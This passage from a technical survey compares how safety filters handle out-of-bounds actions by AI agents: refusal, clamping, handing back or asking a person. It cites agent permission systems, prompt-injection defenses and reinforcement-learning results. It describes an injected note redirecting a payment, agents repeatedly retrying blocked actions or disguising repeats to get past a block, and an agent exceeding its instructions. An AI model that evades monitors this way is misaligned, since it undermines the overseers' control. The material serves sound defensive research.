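With enough freedom, an edit automaton can enforce any policy on finite runs. It holds back every action until the run so far is legal, then releases them together. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. When a customer takes an apple, the monitor waits for the payment before executing both actions. The filter could handle the two-part trade the same way, holding the purchase until the short sale arrives and then executing both or neither.

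AI agents often can't work this way, because they need the result of one action to choose the next. For example, an agent can't decide which search result to open before the search has run. Ligatti and colleagues cover this case with a stricter standard, which requires the monitor to pass each action of a good run before it considers the next. Under this standard, if the program can attempt any actions in any order, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the same policies, which are Schneider's safety properties.

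Even a monitor that can edit actions can't enforce some policies, because a run can be illegal now and become legal later. For example, after a customer takes an apple without yet paying, the monitor would have to change the run in case the customer never pays, but leave it unchanged in case the customer does. A monitor also can't insert an action that requires a password it doesn't have, and it may not be able to compute a correction in time.

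### What should happen to a bad run

Soundness and transparency don't specify what a monitor should do with a bad run. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, discovered this when they tried to prove that the apple-market monitor followed from its inventors' general theorem and found that it didn't. The monitor drawn for the example and the monitor built by the theorem's method treat legal purchases equivalently, but they can produce different results when a customer breaks the rules.

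Suppose a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. The policy requires customers to pay immediately after taking an apple, so the customer broke it with the first one.

| Monitor | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drawn for the example | A warning, then the customer takes two apples and pays for two |
| Built by the theorem's method | Nothing |
| Bielova and Massacci's reading of the policy | A warning, then the customer browses, pays for two apples and takes two |

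In each case no apple leaves the shop unpaid for, so soundness holds. Transparency doesn't apply, because the customer's original run broke the rule. Yet the customer goes home with two apples under one monitor and none under another.

Bielova and Massacci (2012) later made the general point that the two conditions can't distinguish a monitor that makes a small change from one that discards the whole run. For tasks made of repeated rounds, such as a series of purchases, they proposed a monitor that removes only the bad rounds.

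Anyone who chooses refusal also has to choose how much to refuse. If a purchasing agent proposes one order over its limit, the filter could block that order, every order in the same shopping trip, or everything the agent does until a person has reviewed the order. Blocking only that order seems best when the orders are independent. If the agent is buying a printer and ink for it, and the printer is over the limit, the filter should refuse both, since the ink is useless without the printer.

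### Refusal in current agent software

Recent software for language-model agents tends to refuse out-of-bounds actions. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that checks each proposed tool call, meaning a request to run a command or use another program. The system can allow the call, ask for confirmation or deny it, but can't change it. It combines several layers of rules so that a broad permission from the user can't override a restriction for a particular task.

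*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that stages each call without executing it, so that the filter can inspect its exact details, and executes it only after approval. If the call is forbidden, the system rejects it and gives a reason so that the agent can try again. The system also checks the result. If an agent cancels a reservation and the reservation that comes back isn't marked as cancelled, the whole system halts, because its description of what the tool does must be wrong.

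*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that refusals can help an agent finish its task as well as make it safer. The study's filter used small Python functions to check the details of each call against the database. Without it, an agent could make a forbidden change that went unnoticed and left the task impossible to complete. For example, an agent that wrongly cancels a customer's ticket may not be able to get the seat back. The study scored agents on the final state of the database, so blocking a mistake could directly improve an agent's score.

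### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these examples assume that the situation does not get worse while the agent waits. Schneider identified an exception, which is a policy that limits waiting in real time. Suppose a policy says that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since no later action can undo an eleven-second wait, but no halting monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps instead.

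A system may also be outside its limits before the agent acts. *SiLR* (2026) considers agents that operate power grids and data centres, where getting back within the limits can take several actions. A filter that rejects every action that leaves the system out of bounds would block the first step of the recovery.

*SiLR* instead proposes a filter that compares each component of the system before and after an action. Suppose two power lines carry 130% and 110% of their permitted load. An action that changes these loads to 115% and 110% is progress, although both lines are still overloaded. Changing them to 105% and 115% would halve the total overload, from 40 points to 20, but make the second line worse. A filter that checked only the total would approve this action, but *SiLR*'s filter rejects it and lets the agent keep looking.

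### A guardrail that recovers

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument against simply blocking a language model's unsafe actions. Most guardrails, which filter a model's outputs, detect a problem but don't supply a way to fix it. Pandya and colleagues trained one that also takes over and steers the system back to safety. In the terms used here, it refuses the proposed action and executes a fallback action.

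Their method starts from a margin, $\ell(s)$, which measures how far a state is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value function then gives the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \ \min_{t \ge 0} \ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $z$ is the agent's internal representation of the text it has received so far. We need $z$ because a language model receives only a text description of the world. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable.

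For the robot braking in front of a wall, $V$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Reinforcement learning can estimate $V$ for systems where nobody can write down a formula.

The guardrail also needs a value for each action. Leaving out the averaging over chance, this is the smaller of the next margin and the best that the system can do afterwards:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\{\ell(s'),\ V(z')\}$$

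where $s'$ and $z'$ are the state and representation that follow the action. If $Q$ is positive for the proposed action, the guardrail lets it through. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest $Q$. The monitor and the recovery policy therefore come from the same learned function, and the monitor's estimate of when to intervene takes into account what the recovery policy can still achieve.

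Pandya and colleagues estimated $Q$ by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Standard algorithms may not settle on an answer to the equation above, so they used a version with a discount factor:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, this stays close to the original. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model with about a billion parameters, took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task and 150 hours for the shopping task.

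### The driving experiment

In the driving task, a language model reads a description of a simulated car's position and chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car has to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of the road. It moves at a constant speed and can't brake. For this task, the training objective also includes reaching the goal, so the recovery policy can complete the drive by itself.

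They first let each model steer for the whole journey.

| Who steers | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that sees the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| The trained guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| The same small model, trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The remaining 3.9% of the guardrail's drives neither reached the goal nor failed. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence about current models, which are much more capable. The comparison within the small model is more informative, because it suggests that training on actual crashes works much better than training on another model's safety assessments.

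The guardrail's monitor flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which the guardrail's recovery policy failed. But it wrongly rejected just 1% of the actions from which the best possible recovery policy could have kept the car safe.

The researchers then used the guardrail as a filter around three Llama models of different sizes, so that it took over only when its monitor predicted a failure. They compared it with a stop-only guardrail based on Meta's LlamaGuard, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When this guardrail predicted a crash, it blocked the action and the simulation ended.

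The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the crash. The researchers say this lets it "cheat", since a real car would keep moving. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models, because a drive that ends early doesn't reach the goal either. Comparing failure rates alone would therefore favor a guardrail that never helped a car get past an obstacle. The trained guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models.

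Adding a good recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail's monitor didn't substantially improve success. The policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of drives when it steered the whole way, but the monitor reacted only when the very next action would cause a crash. The prompts describe a car that travels 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres, so one decision can move it only about a metre sideways. The obstacles have a radius of about 10 metres on the same scale, so by the time the monitor intervened, even an excellent driver often couldn't have avoided the crash.

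In a third experiment, a language model played the driver, and the guardrail gave it advice when its intended action looked unsafe. This raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. However, the researchers gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre each time, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. When they told the simulated driver to ignore any advice that didn't sound urgent, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

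### The shopping experiment

In the shopping task, a cart holds up to ten items that together cost more than the user's $50 budget. The agent can remove at most five before checkout, so it has to choose the right ones. The test used only eight starting carts. The trained guardrail succeeded on seven (87.5%) and the untrained version of the same model on five (62.5%). GPT-4o also succeeded on seven, without any special training.

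The shopping task is also weaker evidence against refusal than the driving task. An over-budget cart does no harm until someone pays for it. In the experiment, checkout comes after a fixed number of actions, even if the cart is over budget. A real filter could refuse to check out and leave the cart for days. Inaction was dangerous only because the experiment set a deadline. Some real purchases do have deadlines, such as auction bids or seats on a flight that is about to sell out.

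Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end badly. Building one is feasible for a car on a simple road but remains an open problem for many software agents, whose mistakes may depend on how a customer or a supplier reacts. The guardrail learns one fixed definition of failure, so a user who changes the definition may have to retrain it. It also has no formal guarantee, unlike a clamp based on a valid barrier function.

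### A fallback and the time to use it

Refusing an action is safe only if a safe fallback exists and there is still time to use it. For a file deletion, the fallback is to leave the files alone, and there is usually no hurry. A robot can brake if it still has room to stop. A fixed-wing drone needs a different fallback, such as circling in clear airspace.

Predictive safety filters meet this condition in advance by allowing an action only if the system can still reach a safe state afterward. A software filter can do the same by checking, before the first step of a task, that the agent will be able to either finish the task or undo the steps it has taken. A database can usually reverse a half-finished transaction, so the filter can safely refuse a later step. Nobody can reliably recall an email, so before the agent sends one promising a customer a refund, the filter should check that the refund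 is within the agent's limit.

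## The case for handing the action back

Developers of software agents often hand an out-of-bounds action back because the filter has no information about the action's purpose. When the purchasing agent proposes an 800-dollar laptop, the filter can compare the price with the 500-dollar limit. The agent may also have been told that the laptop is for video editing, and the owner knows whether the purchase can wait a month. On this view, the filter should only enforce the limit, and the agent or owner should choose the alternative. Handing the action back takes time, though. Agents may also repeat blocked actions, and people may approve requests without reading them.

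### What the agent knows and what only a person knows

Handing the action back to the agent is quick, and it doesn't require trust, because the filter checks the next proposal too. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund 1,500 dollars to Bob. The agent finds a note in her transactions, planted by an attacker, Eve, and proposes sending Eve the money instead. The filter blocks the transfer and returns a warning that Alice's request doesn't justify this recipient. The agent then proposes paying Bob, and the filter allows it. Halting the agent would have stopped the theft but left Bob unpaid, and clamping the amount would have sent Eve a smaller sum.

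Sometimes the agent doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Only the user knew which job it was, so if a filter had told the agent to try something else, it might have picked the job with the second most similar name.

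A person can also change the limit, which the agent must not be able to do. If the owner decides that the 800-dollar laptop is worth it, the right outcome is to buy it, and the agent can't reach that outcome by searching within a 500-dollar limit.

### One interface with every response

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, lets a developer choose any of these responses for each action. The developer writes a hook, a function that runs after Claude proposes a tool call and before the call executes. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, the toolkit passes the tool's name and proposed arguments to each hook registered for that tool, and each hook can return a decision, changed arguments or both.

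Suppose a developer has given Claude a tool for buying things, and Claude proposes the 800-dollar laptop.

| What the hook returns | What happens to the order | What Claude learns |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The tool pays 800 dollars | The shop's reply |
| Deny, with a reason | The tool pays nothing, and Claude can propose something else | The reason, such as "over the 500-dollar limit" |
| Ask | The owner sees the request and approves or rejects it | Nothing until the owner answers |
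| Defer | The run ends with the order pending, and the application can resume it later | Nothing until the application resumes the run |
| Rewrite to 500 dollars and allow | The tool pays 500 dollars | The shop's reply to a 500-dollar payment |
| Rewrite to 500 dollars and ask | The owner sees a 500-dollar payment and approves or rejects it | Nothing until the owner answers |

A developer would build a clamp here by having the hook rewrite the arguments with the `updatedInput` field. This field replaces all the arguments, so the hook also has to copy over any that should stay the same.

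The hook can attach a reason to any decision, but the decision determines who sees it. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude sees the reason for a denial, the user sees the reason for an "ask", and the reason for an "allow" or a "defer" goes only to a debugging log. So if a hook cuts the payment to 500 dollars and allows it, Claude won't see any reason the developer wrote. To tell Claude about the change, the developer has to put a message in a separate field, which Claude reads alongside the result.

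Claude may still find out from the result that its action was changed. The hooks guide has an example that redirects every file Claude writes into a folder called `/sandbox`. If Claude asks to write `/home/ana/report.txt`, the tool writes `/sandbox/home/ana/report.txt` and includes that path in its result, so Claude can tell Ana where the file is. Claude couldn't detect a change from a shop's reply that said only "payment accepted".

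When hooks disagree, "deny" takes priority over "defer", then "ask", then "allow". The hooks run in parallel, so a developer can't assume that one will finish before another starts. If one hook trims the order to 500 dollars while another denies any order above 500, the denial takes priority and the tool pays nothing. The user's own permission rules work differently, because the toolkit checks them against the rewritten order. A rule that blocks payments over 500 dollars would let the trimmed order through.

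"Ask" and "defer" both send the decision to a person, but "defer" is better suited to when that person is away. It works only in runs without an interactive session, and only when Claude has proposed a single call in that turn. The application could email the owner and resume the run the next morning. The hook then runs again on the same order and can allow it, deny it or defer it again. By default, the toolkit keeps the session for 30 days. The price may change while the order is waiting, so the hook should check it again before allowing the order.

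If a hook hasn't answered within its time limit, 600 seconds by default, the toolkit doesn't run the call and tells Claude that the hook didn't respond. Earlier versions reported the timeout to Claude as a rejection by the user, and unattended sessions stopped to wait for someone who wasn't there.

Anthropic also clamps one value, the time limit Claude can set for a shell command. If Claude sets a limit above the maximum, the tool uses the maximum instead of rejecting the command. A shorter time limit usually does no harm, so having Claude decide again would gain little.

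Other companies offer similar choices. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a tool call that needs approval pauses the run. The application can save the run's state and resume once a person approves or rejects the call. For security work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook*, for agents built on Copilot, can allow a call, deny it, ask for approval or change the arguments. It describes the reason for a denial as an explanation for the user, whereas Anthropic sends the reason to the model. A GitHub hook can also hide a tool's output from the model, so a developer could make a clamp completely silent by changing the arguments and hiding the output.

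UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, for business automation, lets a developer set a rule on a number, such as a price, and choose whether to log the call, remove fields from it, block it or send it to a person. Blocking requires a reason, and UiPath warns that blocking can make the agent fail.

### Filters built on written rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed and tested a small language for writing rules that filter an agent's actions. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, one rule requires the agent to ask the user if the recipient of a money transfer isn't a verified family member. Other rules can stop the agent, execute a preset action, or hand the action back by telling the language model which rule it broke and having it plan a correction.

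The rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. They also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories tested, including pouring water on a laptop, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking a rule's conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds on average to run. These results support rule-based filters in general more than handing back specifically, because the study didn't compare the four responses. The researchers also acted as the user who inspected the risky programs, and they were probably more careful than a typical user.

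*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) hands blocked calls back to the agent by default. Its filter can also end the run or ask the user, but normally it returns a message that explains why the call was blocked, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task. Repeating the task is useful because many blocked calls come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The reminder points the agent back to what the user asked for.

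On AgentDojo, a test of agents under such attacks, the filter cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second test from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks with the filter as without it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the message from that of blocking.

*Progent* also changes what people have to approve. A language model writes a list of permitted calls for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. If the agent finds out that its user's name on the chat service Slack is "alice", the revised list may permit messages only to her. A logic solver then checks whether the new list permits anything the old one didn't. If it does, someone has to approve it. Otherwise, the filter adopts it automatically. Only 6% of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval. The 1.0% figure comes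 from a setup that approved those revisions automatically. When a person reviewed the first list and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

### What a reason is worth

Handing the action back seems to work better than halting the agent. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that ending the run when the filter detected an attack made agents safer but noticeably reduced the share of ordinary tasks they finished, while returning feedback improved both safety and task completion. This comparison doesn't show whether explaining the rejection helps, since an agent that gets no explanation can also keep working.

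Two experiments directly compared rejections with and without an explanation. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and medium-sized language models simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. One version of the filter told the agent only that its call hadn't been executed. The other also told it which rule the call broke and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Ma and colleagues compared a generic denial with a structured reason in 70 test cases.

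| Experiment | Measure | Denial alone | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| | Denied actions that the agent recovered | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| | Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Recovery after a denial | 32.5% | 50% |
| | Repeated denials | 70% | 56.25% |
| | Tasks completed under attack | 52.86% | 60% |

Giving agents a reason for the rejection reduced wasted attempts in both experiments. The evidence that it helps them finish tasks is weaker. In the customer-service experiment, the difference in recovered actions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference in completed tasks wasn't (p = 0.13). In the other experiment, the gain in completed tasks was five cases out of 70.

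Four of the five customer-service models completed more tasks when they received reasons, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once under each condition, so the drop could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that stronger models benefit equally. The low recovery rates are less discouraging because some of the denied actions were forbidden outright, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should give up on those.

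Explaining the rejection to the agent also didn't help the attackers in Ma and colleagues' test, where no attack succeeded with or without an explanation. But a detailed reason can show an agent how to get around a rule as well as how to obey it, and some designers are more cautious. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a call and asks the agent to reconsider without revealing the filter's reasoning.

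A good rejection message includes what the agent could still do. In an example from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent that has read private data and untrusted text tries to send an email. The agent is told that the email could leak the data and is advised not to email external addresses. If the message were only "Blocked", the agent might try another address. The filter in *Environment Steering* (2026) also identifies the records that the corrected arguments should come from, so the agent can revise the rejected call without restarting the task.

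The agent also needs the option to give up. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the filter prompts the agent to either revise the action or drop it, and checks any revision. If the agent couldn't drop the action, it might keep revising a request that has no acceptable version.

Sankar and colleagues also tested an alternative that challenges the case for handing the action back. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 and has spent 60, and the agent proposes to spend 70. If the developer has stated that a smaller amount would still serve the task, a program can find the repair (40) and prove that the rules allow it. The program found such a repair for 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by the value of an argument, in a median of 2 milliseconds. This is a clamp that uses some knowledge of the purpose, which the developer wrote down beforehand. For the other 164 denials,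 the program found no repair among the changes it was allowed to try, so the agent or a person would still have to decide.

### Agents that keep trying

An agent that gets an action back may propose it again. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on locked-down computers. Under the strictest settings, about a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. Trials that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, compared with 1.4 for blocks caused by missing privileges. Some of the network denials may come from programs that retry connections automatically, but the study attributes most of them to persistence.

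Forbidding exact repeats doesn't stop an agent from proposing nearly the same action again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models whose tool calls had failed. One model repeated the same wrong call five times. When the researchers blocked exact repeats, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Similarly, a purchasing agent that was denied at 800 dollars might propose 799.

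A limit on retries keeps the agent from proposing rejected actions indefinitely. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a filter that returns feedback until the agent has made a set number of attempts. The filter then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the attempts. The owner could learn from that history that the agent has looked at six laptops and that none under 500 dollars can run the editing software. This would give the owner a much better basis for a decision than the first request would have.

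### People who approve by habit

Asking a person works only if the person considers the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

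Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users, but that wouldn't easily explain why the blocking rate fell as sessions went on.

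People also turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Asking about everything can therefore leave a user with less protection than asking about a few important things. Delay gives users another reason to turn requests off. If an agent makes 200 requests and each takes 30 seconds to answer, the user spends 100 minutes answering. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes human review as the bottleneck once agents run for hours or several run in parallel.

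Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, hands most blocked actions back to Claude. A separate classifier model reviews the riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, Claude receives the denial with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run, according to Anthropic's engineering account.

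The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, but missed six that the testers had caught. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. Because a blocked action goes back to Claude, such a mistake usually adds one more attempt. If each mistake ended the session, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily.

The classifier is less reliable when the danger depends on what the user meant. The earlier test included 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In those cases, it usually recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It seems sensible for an owner to review purchases well above their limit too,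 provided such requests are rare enough for the owner to read.

In auto mode, Claude Code may also hand a clamped action back to Claude. Suppose a hook cuts a payment from 800 dollars to 500 without also approving it. The classifier reviewed the 800-dollar payment, so Claude Code may deny the changed call and tell Claude that a hook altered it. Claude can then propose the 500-dollar payment itself. If it repeats the changed call exactly, the hook can still block it or send it to the user but can't alter it again. Any payment that then goes through is one that Claude proposed and the classifier reviewed.

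### Why a motor controller can't wait

None of this works for a controller that issues many commands per second. At 100 per second, each decision must be made within 10 milliseconds. The rule checks in *AgentSpec* would fit within that limit, but a new decision from a large language model typically takes a second or more. People are slower still. The Claude Agent SDK can notify a user once a request has waited about six seconds, and by then a robot moving at 2 metres per second would have travelled 12 metres.

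The filter therefore has to clamp the command or brake in the meantime, and handing back can only settle what happens afterwards.

A faster controller wouldn't help much, because most motor controllers can't use a reason for a rejection. A typical one is a neural network that turns sensor readings into a command. If the filter returns the command and the readings haven't changed, the network produces the same command again. Some networks generate commands partly at random, so the filter could keep rejecting them until it got a safe one, but that process wouldn't take the purpose into account.

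Handing back can still work at a higher level of control, where a planner chooses a route every few seconds. If a clamped robot is stuck at a wall, the filter can report to the planner that it has been cutting the speed for the last five seconds, and the planner can choose a route through the door.

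## What an agent in training learns from each response

An agent that trains under a filter learns from results that the filter helped to produce, and it never finds out what its forbidden actions would have done. Oh and colleagues proved that such an agent can still become as good as the best agent that never breaks the limits, provided that the filter is ideal and stays in place after training, although many researchers have assumed that filtering limits how good an agent can become. The proof covers both clamping and refusal, so it is no reason to prefer either. The two responses differ in how quickly and reliably training reaches that level.

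### Why the final result need not suffer

The theorem requires an ideal filter, which executes only safe actions and passes every safe proposal through unchanged. Suppose a robot two metres from a wall may drive at up to 1 metre per second and can propose 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. A filter that clamps turns these into 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, while one that brakes turns them into 0, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. Under either filter the robot can execute only 0, 0.5 or 1. A robot with full knowledge of the limit would choose from the same three speeds, so the best choice is also the same.

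Oh and colleagues make this argument for every state at once. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$. Under a filter $\phi$,

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. For an agent that proposes only safe actions,

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}$$

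The filter executes only safe actions and lets every safe action through, so the two equations cover the same outcomes. They are therefore equivalent, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, they have a single solution. An agent that scores close to the best possible under the filter is equally close to the best safe agent's score, as long as the filter keeps converting its proposals.

The theorem also assumes that each training run starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe, that the filter never changes, and that the learning method would converge without a filter. The agent must still try enough different actions for that method to work.

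The most demanding assumption is that the filter allows everything that is safe. If it holds the robot to 0.5 metres per second where 1 would be safe, the robot learns the best way to drive at 0.5 and arrives late. Most real filters are somewhat too cautious, so they reduce performance to some degree. The theorem also doesn't cover how long training takes. Two filters can lead to the same final score even if one needs ten times as much training.

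### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In the "Goal" task, the car had to reach a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In the "Circle" task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls.

Both filters in the test rejected unsafe actions and executed a learned fallback action instead, so the experiment provides no evidence about clamping. One filter used a learned estimate of danger. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

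With the simulating filter, the car had no safety violations during training in any of the five runs of each task. The estimate-based filter let some violations through, but fewer than either of two learners without a filter had. One was an ordinary learner whose run ended whenever it broke a limit, and the other had a budget for violations.

On the Goal task, both filtered cars finished with scores similar to the ordinary learner's. On the Circle task, the car with the simulating filter learned much faster and finished with a significantly higher score than the others. The researchers think the tasks' layouts explain the difference. Fast driving earns the most reward on the circle but often takes the car into a wall, so an unfiltered car wastes much of its training. On the Goal task, the direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway, so the filter has less to remove.

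The zero doesn't cover the fallback's own training, which took two million steps, while the agent trained for 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task. An engineer can reuse the fallback for other tasks if the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

### When different proposals give the same result

Clamping makes one part of the learning harder because different proposals can lead to the same executed action, a problem called action aliasing. At two metres from the wall, clamping reduces proposals of 1.2 and 3 metres per second to 1, so both earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects training.

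Aliasing is harmless under the filter if the limit is the best speed, because every proposal of 1 or more then produces the best result. It causes trouble when the best speed is lower, for example when the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee and should drive at 0.6. The robot's reward in this example is minus the squared difference between its actual speed and 0.6. In the last two columns, the reward also includes a penalty of 0.5 times the squared distance between the proposed and executed speeds.

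| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.16 | 2.00 | −2.16 |

An agent that proposes 3 gets no more reward for trying 2.9 or 2.5 unless there is a penalty, in which case every small reduction increases its reward. Once its proposals fall below 1, the penalty disappears and the agent learns from the ordinary reward to propose 0.6.

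A fixed penalty, such as 1 for every intervention, would penalize actions of 1.2 and 3 equally, so the agent would learn that crossing the limit is bad but not which way to go from 3. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none. Markgraf and colleagues report that Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this in 2025 on real quadrotors (drones with four rotors).

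The effect on learning is easiest to follow in methods that train two neural networks. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow. Training moves the actor's choice in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. If $\theta$ stands for the actor's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(s)$ for its proposal and $q$ for the critic's estimate, then

$$\text{change in } \theta \ \propto \ \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{\partial q(s,a)}{\partial a}$$

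When speeds above 1 are clamped to 1, an accurate critic gives them all the same estimate. Its slope there is zero, which makes the actor's gradient zero too, so an actor that proposes a speed of 3 keeps proposing it. Markgraf and Sawant's group calls this a "flat-lining critic". A less accurate critic can do better because its estimates usually slope a little where they should be flat, and that slope may happen to point in the right direction.

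When a command has several parts, the agent loses information only about the parts the filter changes. If the filter cuts a robot's speed towards a wall but not its speed along the wall, the agent still learns about motion along the wall. In a corner, where two limits apply at once, it may learn nothing about either direction.

Some agents choose their actions partly at random, which helps if some of their proposals fall below the limit. An agent whose proposals range from 0.8 to 1.6 will sometimes drive slower than 1 and discover that this earns more, but one whose proposals range from 2.5 to 3.5 won't discover this because it never drives slower than 1.

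### The filter as part of the world or part of the agent

Engineers can fit a clamp into training in two ways. They can treat it as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the learning method. If the limit is 1 and the agent proposes 3, the environment responds as if the agent had proposed 1. Engineers can instead treat the clamp as the last layer of the agent's policy, which makes 1 the agent's action, and calculate how that action depends on the original proposal.

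In principle, building the filter into the policy gives the agent better information. The critic rates only executed speeds, so at 1 it can correctly indicate that slower would be better. In the coffee example, its slope there is −0.8. But the calculation then multiplies that slope by the effect of the proposal on the executed speed:

$$\frac{\partial \min(a, 1)}{\partial a} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a > 1 \end{cases}$$

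For a proposal of 3, the product is again zero. This "zero gradient" is worse than a flat critic because it comes from the filter's exact formula, so no error in the critic can make it nonzero.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both arrangements have the same best achievable score. For methods with a partly random policy and a critic that rates states instead of actions, they also proved that every training update is identical. The choice matters for methods with a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state.

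The arrangements were compared on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The agents learned with either TD3, which has a deterministic policy, or A2C, whose policy is partly random. Each configuration had seven training runs, with ten tests per run.

They also tried to compensate for the lost information. When the filter was in the environment, they penalized the squared distance, as in the coffee example. When it was in the policy, they either added that distance to the training objective or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. Adding the distance to the objective can move a proposal only as far as the limit, while the second critic can move it further inside.

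These are the average scores for TD3, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

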